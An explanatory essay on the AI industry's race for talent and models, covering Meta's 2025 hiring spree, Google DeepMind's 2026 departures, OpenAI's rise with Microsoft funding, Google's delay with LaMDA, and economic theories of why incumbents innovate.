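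Regulators looked into these deals but did little about them. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in September 2024 that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team counted as a merger, which gave it the power to intervene. It then cleared the deal because Inflection had been too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. The European Commission also dropped the matter that month, after the EU's highest court limited its power to review small mergers. US agencies reportedly made inquiries about all three deals. This scrutiny doesn't seem to have deterred Google. In 2025 it made a $2.4 billion deal to bring Varun Mohan, the chief executive of the coding startup Windsurf, to DeepMind, according to NDTV Profit's *Joshua Gross Rejoins Meta From Thinking Machines Lab*.

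### Meta's hiring drive of 2025

Meta is the best test of whether a company can buy its way to the frontier, because it started from a recent failure and spent more openly than any other company. After its Llama 4 models disappointed in spring 2025, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg rebuilt the company's AI organization. Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a supplier of training data, and hired Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang to lead the new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. In an internal memo that Fortune (2025) reported on 30 June, Zuckerberg named 11 researchers who had joined from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

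Accounts of the researchers' pay differ, partly because the people giving them had a stake in the matter. Altman, who was losing staff, said on a podcast that Meta was offering OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million and even more in yearly pay. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* put the top offers at over $100 million in total for the first year, and cited a WIRED report of packages of up to $300 million over four years. Meta responded that only a few leadership posts came with $100 million, and that this was the whole package, not a bonus, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 in *小扎7亿重金挖来，华人AI大牛要离职创业，探索对人类未来至关重要的事* (2026). A year later, *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*, by the analysts Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026), described offers worth several hundred million dollars, and sometimes more than $1 billion. Most of these figures are for offers rather than signed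 contracts, so what most recruits received remains unclear.

Meta took people from weaker rivals as well as from the leaders. Ruoming Pang, who ran the team that built Apple's AI models, left for Meta in July 2025. Gurman (2025), in *Apple loses its top AI models executive to Meta's hiring spree*, called it another setback for Apple's struggling AI efforts. Meta also tried to buy two startups led by former OpenAI executives, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. Both refused, and Meta then hired a co-founder of each, Daniel Gross and Andrew Tulloch, according to Verdict's *AI startups are losing talent; Are defections the de facto?*. The link between the failed bid for Thinking Machines Lab and Tulloch's move is only a rumor. Nine years earlier, Tulloch's $800,000 salary had worried Brockman.

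### What Meta's money bought

The first model from Meta's new group was mediocre. *Introducing Muse Spark* presented it in April 2026, about ten months after the hiring drive began. Kan and colleagues found that it trailed two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, on most benchmarks. They said one could call this a step backward, since some of Meta's Llama 3 models had been the best open-weight models when they came out. They were more impressed by how quickly it improved. In July they tried an updated version, Muse Spark 1.1, and judged it about equal to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 for general agentic work, though they did not plan to move any of their own work to it.

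Meta's autumn releases were much stronger. In October, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced two models with state-of-the-art performance on personal and professional agent tasks. Three days later, ETV Bharat's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026) reported, the company released Muse Spark Open, which Wang called the most capable American open-weight model to date. In November, Meta released a small model, Muse Ember. It matches the best score of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 on a widely used index of model intelligence at about a third of the cost per task, according to Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026).

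Meta went from an embarrassing release to competitive models in about a year and a half. It is hard to say how much of that the recruits achieved, because Meta increased its data and compute at the same time. Kan and colleagues say a frontier model needs both, along with talent. Meta had assigned about 3,000 of its engineers to write practice tasks for models, and was building five data center campuses of at least a gigawatt each. The analysts projected that by the end of 2026 it would have more AI compute than either OpenAI or Anthropic, although it would use a good part of that for recommendations and advertising. A company with those resources and ordinary staff might also have improved a lot. But Meta had plenty of money and chips when it made Llama 4, which suggests that the people, or how it organized them, made some difference.

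Some recruits left quickly. Business Insider, as cited by Gizmodo, reported that at least eight people had left the superintelligence group within about two months, though some were longtime Meta employees. Meta told reporters that only one of three researchers whose exits drew attention, Ethan Knight, had belonged to its small core team, TBD Lab. The Decoder (2025) dismissed this distinction as hair-splitting, but it affects any count of how many expensive recruits left.

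Later departures clearly involved central figures. Jiahui Yu, one of the 11 researchers in Zuckerberg's memo, announced in August 2026 that he was leaving to found a company, and by then Pang had also left. Tulloch left in September (Albergotti, 2026, *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*). In October Meta parted with the team it had hired from the startup Virtue AI, and a spokesperson said the arrangement had not "worked out as planned" (Gold, 2026, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*).

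However, a recruit who leaves may still have been a good investment. Yu stayed for about 14 months, during which his team released Muse Spark and models for generating images and video. Tulloch put off leaving until Meta had launched its Muse assistant and a new family of models. Meta seems to have got the work it wanted from both of them, but it could not buy exclusive use of what they had learned there.

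A study of Wall Street stock analysts suggests when hiring stars works. *Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008) followed leading analysts who changed employers. On average, their performance dropped at once and stayed lower for at least five years, but those who moved with teammates, or to a firm with better resources, showed no significant decline. Training a large model depends on colleagues and equipment at least as much as analyzing stocks does, so the pattern is probably similar. If so, Meta was sensible to hire in groups. Fortune (2025) reported that it had signed four OpenAI researchers, including Yu, on a single Friday, and it later hired five founding members of Thinking Machines. The study also suggests that a company without good infrastructure would get less from the same people, however much it paid them.

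### Google's departures in 2026

Google lost several prominent researchers in the summer of 2026. Shazeer announced on 18 June that he was joining OpenAI, less than two years after Google had paid to bring him back. Jumper's move to Anthropic became public within a day of that, and two of his AlphaFold colleagues, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed him. Adler had been working on AI for coding and Pritzel on training Gemini, so Google was losing people from its main product as well as its science projects.

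In August Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left after 27 years at the company to found a startup called Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, Google will invest in Discovery Loop and supply its cloud computing, so it keeps an interest in what the four produce. Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of DeepMind the same day to become its chairman.

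At an event in Cannes in June, Hassabis had already responded to the suggestion that Google was losing the contest. He said that talent moves between all the leading labs and that "we win our fair share", and added that Google had by far the biggest and broadest group of researchers. His claim about the group is plausible, but it doesn't establish that Google wins its fair share, because a group can become less important while remaining the largest.

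Zeki Data, a British company, has published the most detailed figures on hiring and departures. Nolan explains that it used public information from August 2026 to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies, excluding managers and executives. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one who left. In the third quarter of 2026, it hired about two. In 2025, Meta hired 3 people for each one who left, OpenAI hired 5.7 and Anthropic hired 22. Of the people who had left DeepMind in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

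These ratios exaggerate the differences in loyalty, because they also depend on how fast a company is growing. A lab that loses 10% of its staff in a year but still grows by 20% has hired three people for each one who left, while a lab that loses the same share but grows by 150% has hired 16. Zeki estimates that since 2022 research and engineering staff have grown by about 27% a year at DeepMind, 97% at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic, so much of Anthropic's high ratio may reflect its expansion. However, Anthropic was also the most common destination for people leaving DeepMind, which growth can't explain.

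Zeki also reported that DeepMind had a net loss in language models and multimodal systems (models that also handle images or sound), since 19.2% of leavers specialized in those areas and only 15.6% of joiners did. But DeepMind was hiring more people than it lost. With two joiners for each leaver, it would lose about 19 such specialists in 100 departures and gain about 31 in 200 arrivals. By that calculation, the number of these specialists at DeepMind grew, though their share of the staff fell.

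Love and colleagues quote a 2025 finding by the venture capital firm SignalFire that engineers were nearly 11 times more likely to move from DeepMind to Anthropic than from Anthropic to DeepMind. If SignalFire compared raw numbers of moves, DeepMind's larger size would explain part of the gap.

The main weakness of all these figures is that they count everyone equally. If a few people really are worth $100 million each, losing them could hurt Google more than a thousand ordinary hires would help. There is some sign of harm at Google. In August, Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late, and some people at the company told Axios that low morale was part of the reason. But a delay can also cause low morale and departures, so the exits may be as much a result of Google's trouble as a cause.

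On balance, Hassabis was right that Google could still recruit, but "fair share" overstates its success. In 2022–23 DeepMind made 49% of all research and advanced engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. By 2025–26 its share had dropped to 18.6%, the steepest fall Zeki recorded for any major lab in any region. Some fall was inevitable once other labs started recruiting there.

### Money against mission, compute and freedom to publish

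When Meta recruited researchers from OpenAI in 2025, Altman told his staff that "missionaries will beat mercenaries". OpenAI's early pay gives this some support. Brockman valued a 0.12% stake in Y Combinator's stock at $125,000. At that rate, the 0.25% given to founding team members was worth about $260,000, which brought their yearly package to roughly $535,000. Zaremba joined on those terms even though Facebook had talked of $1.25 million. He apparently gave up more than half his potential pay to join a nonprofit with no track record, although Facebook never put its offer in writing.

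It is now harder to tell whether researchers change companies for the mission or for the money. In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both close to going public, and staff who joined before the listings could expect their shares to become much easier to sell. A researcher who believed in Anthropic's mission and one who wanted to get rich might therefore both have joined the company. A source told Axios that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was concerned about new people coming for the money. Some researchers also expect AI to automate much of their work before long, which gives them a reason to take the highest offer while their skills are still scarce.

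Compute can matter as much as pay, because a researcher can't test a large-scale idea without it. Shortly before Shazeer left Google, the company reassigned computing power from one of his projects to a team in London, two people told Love and colleagues. He had also been working on a new variant of the Transformer, with promising results. Shazeer has not said why he left, so the timing may be a coincidence. But the episode shows that even a company with more compute than almost anyone can leave a leading researcher short of it, and higher pay would not have replaced what he lost.

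Researchers also care about publishing, because papers earn them a reputation outside their employer. In January 2016 OpenAI's Sutskever wrote to Musk that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now because it helped recruitment. DeepMind restricted publication once it had more to protect. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that it had introduced stricter reviews and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, told Nolan that DeepMind's loss of talent grew worse at about the same time. One former engineer said that people who had joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google".

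The timing doesn't prove that the embargo drove people away, because DeepMind was also shifting staff to Gemini and competitors were raising their offers. But the embargo may well have been partly self-defeating. Restricting papers keeps a company's methods from outside readers, but if it also pushes researchers to a competitor, that competitor gets the methods anyway, along with tacit knowledge the papers would have left out.

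Startups led by well-known researchers raise money easily but find it harder to keep a team together. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, raised $1.1 billion for his new company, Ineffable Intelligence. Thinking Machines raised $2 billion within months of its founding in February 2025, then lost four co-founders in about a year. One of them, Luke Metz, left for OpenAI in January 2026 and had moved to Meta by August, according to MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026).

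## How did OpenAI get ahead of Google?

OpenAI's founders set out to beat Google. The earliest exchange in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* dates from 25 May 2015, when Sam Altman, who then ran Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", in which case it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a nonprofit that would own the technology on the world's behalf and pay its staff the way a startup does.

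OpenAI's founders feared Google's power more than its profits. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that they shared Musk's concern that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind could create one. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that outperforms people at most valuable work.) They were thinking of a system that would be decisive in the strong sense. OpenAI's achievement in 2022 was more modest. It released a chatbot that the public wanted before Google released one, and a few months later it also had the best language model.

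### The price of competing with Google

In early 2016 Sutskever had ranked good ideas above large computing clusters. By June 2017 he had changed his mind, and he explained why in an update to Musk. A big cluster used to let a lab run more experiments at once, but not run a single large experiment faster, so a university could still compete with Google. Engineers had since learned to spread one experiment over hundreds of chips, so a lab needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger to compete. He now attributed 95% of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly.

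A month later he estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's two AI labs, had about 100,000 GPUs, the chips most developers use to train neural networks. OpenAI had 600, and he wanted 5,000. His comparison is rough, because he was guessing at a competitor's resources while asking for money, but nobody in the emails disputed that Google was far ahead.

Musk concluded that OpenAI could not beat Google without changing. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who led AI work at Musk's car company Tesla, sent him a chart of papers submitted to a leading deep learning conference. Google had submitted 83, and the top universities 20 to 30 each. Musk forwarded the chart to OpenAI's leaders and told them they were on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman made the fair point that OpenAI did not encourage its staff to write papers.

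Karpathy's argument about money was harder to answer. Google could easily afford DeepMind even if DeepMind never earned anything, whereas OpenAI was spending donations. If OpenAI kept publishing its advances, Google could also copy them almost immediately and apply them on a larger scale. Karpathy suggested that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla and use Tesla's profits to fund its work. According to OpenAI (2024), Musk had already asked for majority ownership, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive, and the others had refused. Musk left the board in February 2018. OpenAI published this account after Musk sued the company, but the emails broadly support the account.

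The nonprofit always had far less money than Google. OpenAI says it received less than $45 million in total from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Kahn (2020) reported in *Inside big tech's quest for human-level A.I* that DeepMind's expenses, including staff and computing, were $746 million in 2018 alone.

On 26 December 2018 Musk, a founder of OpenAI, wrote that its chance of being relevant, compared with DeepMind and Google, was "0%. Not 1%" unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. He added that several hundred million dollars would not be enough, because the work needed billions a year immediately. On the same day Eric Lehman, an engineer at Google, warned the company's search leaders that a startup might overtake it, as OpenAI later did. Lehman had noticed that a rival no longer needed Google's data, but his email hardly discussed the need for something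 like Google's money, which Musk had noticed.

### Microsoft's six months with BERT

OpenAI got the money from Microsoft after several years of mutual irritation. In September 2016 Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million worth of computing over three years for $10 million, if OpenAI would promote Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Musk wrote that the terms made him "feel nauseous", and Microsoft dropped the promotion clause. When OpenAI later needed far more computing for a system that played the video game Dota 2, Microsoft declined to subsidize the computing, and OpenAI went to Google instead.

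By January 2018 a Microsoft executive, Brett Tanzer, was struggling to find colleagues who would sponsor a bigger deal with OpenAI, according to internal emails that GeekWire described. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI was treating the company "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". Tanzer warned that OpenAI's people had been visiting Amazon. Microsoft seems to have worried about losing a cloud customer to Amazon at least as much as about Google's research.

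Scott had become much more worried about Google by 12 June 2019, when he emailed Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and co-founder Bill Gates. He admitted in *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Scott, 2019) that he had been "highly dismissive" while the leading labs were competing over game-playing stunts. He changed his mind when they used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft couldn't easily replicate.

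Scott's example was BERT-large, the 340-million-parameter version of Google's model. Microsoft had the template, but needed about six months to train its own copy because its infrastructure "wasn't up to the task". Google had already had the model for at least six months when Microsoft started, so it had a year to put BERT into its products and move on to larger models. Scott saw the results in Google Search, which had jumped by 10 percentage points on one measure of question answering that Microsoft tracked, and in Gmail's autocomplete, which was getting "scarily good". Microsoft had very good machine learning staff in Bing, its search engine, and elsewhere, but its core deep learning teams were very small. He judged the company "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning.

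This qualifies what Lehman inferred from BERT. Anyone could adapt the model Google had released, but Microsoft wanted to be able to train one from scratch, because nobody was going to release the larger models that would follow. Google's training run had taken only days, so most of Microsoft's six months probably went on engineering that no paper had described. Microsoft was the first company on Lehman's list and one of the richest in the world. If it found this hard, access to methods and compute was a bigger obstacle than he had assumed.

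Nadella replied the same day that the email explained "why I want us to do this", and copied in the chief financial officer. In July Microsoft announced that it would invest $1 billion in OpenAI. The exchange probably mattered less than Confino (2024) suggests in *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*, which presents it as what set the investment in motion. Altman had told Musk in December 2018 that he was working on a deal to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft. In March 2019 Altman said he was discussing a multibillion-dollar investment with an investor he did not name. Nadella's reply also suggests that he already wanted the deal and was glad to have the case for it in writing.

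The documents show that fear of Google was one motive among Microsoft's leaders, but not that it was the main one, and much of Scott's email is still redacted. Microsoft also had ordinary commercial reasons to invest. OpenAI agreed to use Azure exclusively, so part of the $1 billion would come back as cloud revenue, and Microsoft became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling its technology. Kahn adds that DeepMind's fame had given Google an edge in hiring researchers and perhaps in selling cloud services.

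OpenAI had to change its legal form before it could take the money, because a nonprofit can't pay investors a return. In March 2019 it created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. In a draft of the announcement, OpenAI said it expected to need "many billions of dollars" and had been unable to raise that much as a nonprofit.

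### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

OpenAI spent much of the new computing power on a series of language models called GPT, short for generative pre-trained transformer. They use Google's Transformer design but are trained differently from BERT. BERT learns to fill in hidden words, which makes it good at judging a passage that already exists. A GPT model learns to predict what comes next from only the text so far, so it can write by adding its prediction to the text and repeating the step. BERT was more useful to Google, which had a search engine to improve. OpenAI had none, and its design turned out to suit a chatbot, because a GPT model can answer a question by continuing the text after it.

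OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters and could extend a few sentences into several coherent paragraphs. GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, about 500 times as many as BERT-large. OpenAI trained it on a cluster that Microsoft supplied, and it could do few-shot learning the year before Google completed MUM.

In January 2020, a few months before GPT-3, Kahn found little support outside OpenAI for its belief in ever larger networks. The psychologist Gary Marcus said the company ascribed "the quality of magic" to deep learning, and the computer scientist Ben Recht asked whether it had heard of the law of diminishing returns. Recht had a point, since each improvement in prediction takes much more compute than the last. But the improvements kept producing abilities that people would pay for. The skepticism helped OpenAI, because few competitors were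 willing to spend as much on a single model.

Google had the means to compete with OpenAI, but probably spread them too thinly. In 2017, Sutskever heard that Google Brain's experiments were using up DeepMind's share of the company's chips. In a hypothetical example, a large company that divides 100,000 chips equally among 100 projects gives each project 1,000. A small lab with 10,000 chips can put 8,000 into one model and train it with eight times as much compute. That Google spread its chips too thinly is an inference, because how it divided them in these years is not public. The inference fits with Google's decision to merge Brain and DeepMind in April 2023, after the company had fallen behind.

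A model that only predicts text makes a poor assistant. It may respond to a question with more questions, as if it were writing an exam. OpenAI corrected this with reinforcement learning from human feedback. It paid people to write good answers and to rank several answers from the model, trained a second network to predict those rankings, and then adjusted the model to produce answers that the second network scored highly. This took much less compute than pretraining. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the full GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

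OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot built like this, on 30 November 2022. NDTV's *Satya Nadella Proud Of OpenAI Investment Amid Elon Musk's Lawsuit* puts Microsoft's total commitment at $13 billion. Microsoft added $10 billion of that in January 2023, so it had committed about $3 billion by the time ChatGPT was released, or roughly $1 billion a year. Musk was therefore right that OpenAI needed vastly more money, but he overestimated how much it needed to catch Google. He had made an exception in his forecast for a dramatic change in resources, which Microsoft provided.

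Lehman had listed Microsoft and "even a startup" as separate possibilities, but the system came from the two together. This matters for his argument because OpenAI could hire from Google and read its papers, but it depended on another large company for scale. Microsoft's investment was a gamble. Nadella testified in 2026 that it had worked out well "because we took the risk", and by then Microsoft's stake was worth an estimated $135 billion.

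### Why Google held back

Google had its own chatbot, LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications). It became famous in the summer of 2022 when Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, wrongly claimed that it was sentient. Grant and Metz of The New York Times judged that it could rival ChatGPT. In April 2022 Google had also described PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3. Google therefore had the technology by November 2022, so its delay must have another explanation.

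Google's executives have said that it kept its chatbot, LaMDA, from the public because of concerns about errors and quality. At a staff meeting in December 2022, soon after ChatGPT appeared, an employee asked whether this had been a "missed opportunity", according to Entrepreneur. Jeff Dean, then head of AI at Google, answered that wrong information carried much more "reputational risk" for Google, which had to move "more conservatively than a small startup", CNBC reported. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in a 2025 interview that the chatbot "still had a lot of issues" and was not yet good enough for people to accept it from Google. He thought Google would probably have launched it a few months later if things had gone differently (quoted in Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*).

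Both men were explaining a failure after the event, and caution is a more flattering explanation than complacency. But later events suggest the risk was real. In February 2023 an advertisement for Bard, Google's answer to ChatGPT, included a false claim about a space telescope, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Later, the AI summaries in Google's search results included advice to eat glue and rocks. ChatGPT also made many mistakes, but its users had not spent 20 years relying on OpenAI for facts, as they had with Google.

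Other people suspected that Google was protecting its advertising, which brought in more than 80% of its revenue. If a search returned a single good answer instead of a page of links and ads, people would have little reason to click anything. Amr Awadallah, a former Google employee, told Grant and Metz that the company had "a business model issue". This is plausible, but it came from outsiders with an interest in the matter. Awadallah ran a startup building similar technology, and Sridhar Ramaswamy, who made a related argument, had left Google's advertising business to run a competing search engine. Neither Dean nor Pichai mentioned advertising as a reason for keeping LaMDA back.

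Cost also gave Google a reason to hold back. Its MUM model had already been expensive and slow to run. John Hennessy, Alphabet's chairman, told Reuters in February 2023 that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as a standard keyword search, though he expected the cost to fall quickly. Suppose, using invented figures, that a search brings in 3 cents of advertising and costs 0.2 cents to answer, leaving Google a profit of 2.8 cents. If the cost rises tenfold to 2 cents, the profit falls to 1 cent. If people also click on half as many ads, Google loses half a cent on every search. Google never said that cost decided the matter. OpenAI earned nothing from search, so it had no such profit to lose, and Microsoft was paying for its computers.

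Google's caution also explains only part of OpenAI's lead. OpenAI finished training GPT-4, the successor to the model in ChatGPT, in August 2022, three months before it released ChatGPT. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, it was clearly better than anything Google offered. If Google had released LaMDA in 2021, it would probably have been first with a popular chatbot, but OpenAI might still have passed it with GPT-4.

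### What an incumbent gains by replacing its own product

Economists have long argued over whether a dominant company has less reason than a newcomer to launch a new product. Suppose the dominant company earns 10 a year from its current product, and a replacement would earn 12. If no rival can build the replacement, the dominant company gains only 2 a year by launching it, because it gives up the 10. A newcomer would gain the full 12.

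Kenneth Arrow analyzed the incentive to make inventions that lower production costs in *Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962). He defined a monopolist's incentive as its profit after the invention minus its profit before it, so the existing profit "acts as a strong disincentive to further innovation". Economists now call this the replacement effect. Arrow assumed that only the monopolist could invent in its market, and he explicitly excluded temporary monopolies that newcomers could attack with their own inventions. Google's position in 2022 looks more like one of these temporary monopolies.

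Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed in 1982 how the threat of a rival changes the result. Suppose a rival will launch the new product if the incumbent doesn't, cutting the incumbent's profit from 10 to 4. Launching first would earn the incumbent 12 instead of 4, so it is worth 8. The rival's product would compete with the incumbent's old one, which would lower prices, so the two companies would earn less in total than a monopolist. If the rival would earn 6, it will spend at most 6 to launch first, and the incumbent can outspend it. A monopoly can therefore survive a new technology by spending enough to launch it before a rival does.

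This argument needs strong assumptions, which Gilbert (2006) himself lists in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*. The firm that spends the most must be practically certain to win, the prize must be a patent that keeps everyone else out, and there must be no other way into the market. None of these holds for chatbots. Google patented the Transformer, but competitors have used the design freely.

Jennifer Reinganum objected in 1983 that research is uncertain. Spending more makes success more likely but doesn't guarantee it, for either the incumbent or the rival. Until the rival succeeds, the incumbent keeps earning its 10, and hurrying would only end that income sooner. The table shows the average value of launching first for different chances that a rival would otherwise launch first. In the middle column, the old product still earns 4 after the rival's launch, and in the last column it earns nothing.

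| Chance that a rival launches if the incumbent doesn't | Value of launching first if the old product keeps earning 4 | Value of launching first if the old product becomes worthless |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 2 |
| 10% | 2.6 | 3 |
| 50% | 5 | 7 |
| 90% | 7.4 | 11 |
| 100% | 8 | 12 |
| *The rival's own gain from launching* | *6* | *12* |

When the new product makes the old one worthless, the incumbent has less to gain than the rival, unless the rival is certain to launch, in which case they have the same amount to gain. When the old product survives, the incumbent has more to gain only if it thinks the rival's chance of launching is above two in three. The table simplifies Reinganum's model, in which each firm chooses how much to spend on research while anticipating the other's choice. *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (Reinganum, 1984), a direct reply to Gilbert and Newbery,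 concluded that the incumbent invests less than the challenger and will win the patent less than half the time.

Gilbert accepts the result only for inventions that make the old technology obsolete. He found plausible numerical examples in which the incumbent invests more than twice as fast as the entrant when the old technology remains a close substitute for the new one. The answer to the dispute therefore depends largely on whether chatbots make search engines obsolete, which nobody knew in 2022.

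### Does Google's behavior fit the models?

The replacement effect explains Google's research poorly, but it fits better with what Google chose to release. A company that wanted to protect its old product should have spent little on the technology that threatened it, yet Google invented the Transformer and built BERT, LaMDA and PaLM. Google put BERT into search within about a year, because better answers made search more valuable. It held back LaMDA, which might have drawn people away from search.

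Dean's explanation predicts the same pattern. In search, BERT helped to select passages that other people had written, whereas LaMDA wrote its own sentences and could invent facts. Google was slow with LaMDA, which threatened both its advertising and its reputation, so we can't tell from the pattern which mattered more. The two are similar economically, because a reputation for accuracy is another asset that the incumbent would put at risk and the newcomer doesn't have. It therefore belongs with the 10 in Arrow's subtraction.

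Google responded quickly to the release of ChatGPT. Its management declared a "code red", and Grant and Metz obtained a memo and a recording confirming that Pichai had upended the work of numerous groups. Google reassigned teams from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to build AI products in time for a conference expected in May. Pichai called in the company's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, for several meetings, according to ETCentric's *Google Taps Page and Brin to Take on ChatGPT for AI Search*. Google had opened Bard to the public by March 2023.

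LaMDA can hardly have improved that much in a few weeks, so the main change was probably in what Google expected its rivals to do. In the table, raising the chance of a rival launch from 10% to 100% increases the value of launching from 2.6 to 8, with no change in the technology. Lehman's email can be read as an early attempt to persuade Google that a rival launch was likely. There is no record of how likely the company's leaders thought it was before November 2022.

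OpenAI had already launched, though, so it was strictly too late for Gilbert and Newbery's strategy of keeping a rival out. Suppose Google could now expect a profit of 4 without a chatbot and 7 with one. Launching would be worth 3, much less than the 8 that keeping OpenAI out would have been worth. But Google also had less reason to wait, because chatbots could now destroy its old profit whether or not it launched one. ChatGPT's popularity had also shown that people would tolerate a chatbot's mistakes, which lowered the risk to Google's reputation. So the sudden change fits both explanations, just as the earlier delay does.

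Alphabet's annual reports show that revenue from search advertising rose from $162 billion in 2022 to $198 billion in 2024, instead of collapsing as feared. Gilbert had warned that Arrow's result does not directly apply to new products, because a company can sell the old and new products side by side and earn more from both together. Google did roughly this when it put AI answers above its search results and offered a separate chatbot. If its executives did delay LaMDA to protect advertising, they seem to have overestimated the danger.

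### The lead changes hands again

Google took three years to recover fully. Its first Gemini model, released in December 2023, led to a backlash over inaccurate images and text. In November 2025 it launched Gemini 3 and added it to its products, including search, the same day. The model's strong scores in mathematics, coding and reasoning about images alarmed OpenAI. On 1 December Altman declared a "code red" of his own. He told staff that OpenAI would delay other projects, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT, and that a new reasoning model due the following week beat Gemini 3 in internal tests.

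OpenAI still had the larger audience. Goldman gives 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT and 650 million monthly users for Gemini. The gap was wider than these figures suggest, because a monthly count includes people who use a product too rarely to appear in most weekly counts. But OpenAI was losing money and hoped to raise another $100 billion, so even a temporary loss of its technical lead was dangerous.

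Google then fell behind again. It presented Gemini 3.5 Pro in May 2026 and promised to release it the next month, but by August it had missed three deadlines. Its strongest available model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, ranked below models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese developers on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), a DeepMind engineer said the trouble had started the previous summer, when Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. Competitors were meanwhile working on coding and on agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. Google acknowledged that it needed to improve in both.

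If the engineer is right, search slowed Google down again, but not in the way Arrow described. Coding tools don't replace search, so Google had no profit to lose by building them. Its managers seem to have watched the rival that threatened their main business and given too little attention to a market where they had nothing to defend. But the account is anonymous and comes from someone inside a demoralized lab. Google's loss of senior researchers that summer may also have played a part.

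When Hassabis stepped aside in August, Koray Kavukcuoglu began running DeepMind day to day, reporting directly to Pichai. According to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*, Google did not attribute the change to delayed models, though Pichai told staff that the company had to "accelerate all this work". Some outsiders were much gloomier, including a former Google engineer who wrote that it was "so over" for the company.

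That was premature. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Carbon, one of Google's next generation of models, first. The reorganization can't fully explain this result, since Google said it was already training Gemini 4 by early August. Google attributed the strong results of another model in the family, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and organizational investment. In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took first place on the index and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second.

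These swings resemble a later model of Reinganum's, in *Innovation and Industry Evolution*, where each new invention replaces the last. A firm enjoys a temporary monopoly but "is soon overthrown by a more inventive challenger", and then becomes one of the challengers, as Google did after 2022 and again in 2026. Her explanation of why leaders lose fits less well. In her model, leaders invest less than everyone else because they have profits to protect, but OpenAI was spending more than it earned when Gemini 3 caught up.

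Google's profits have also helped it come back, which Arrow's subtraction leaves out. A company that earns 10 from an old product has a weaker reason to replace it, but it can also pay for several failed attempts. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that winning on models was "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas Google could do very well without being at the frontier, because it also owns chips, a cloud business and popular products. In 2018 Musk thought this kind of wealth made Google unbeatable. Google lost the lead anyway, but its wealth has allowed it to stay in the competition after falling behind twice.

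## What became of the other companies on the 2018 list?

In December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models. When Lehman wrote his email, OpenAI was three years old and Anthropic did not exist. Google's wealth kept it in the competition, but the other companies on Lehman's list have not caught up despite similar wealth. Microsoft, Baidu, Yandex, Amazon and Apple have not released a general model of their own that clearly matches the leaders' models, although Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI and Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic.

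### How the models rank

The Intelligence Index, an independent measure, combines nine tests into a single score. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported in November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had taken first place with 65, passing Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

Knowledge work, coding, science and a general category each count for a quarter of the score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (Raschka, 2026, *aa intelligence index*). The general category includes 3,000 factual questions, on which a model also earns credit for not guessing (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). The tests mostly use English text, which may put Chinese and Russian developers at some disadvantage.

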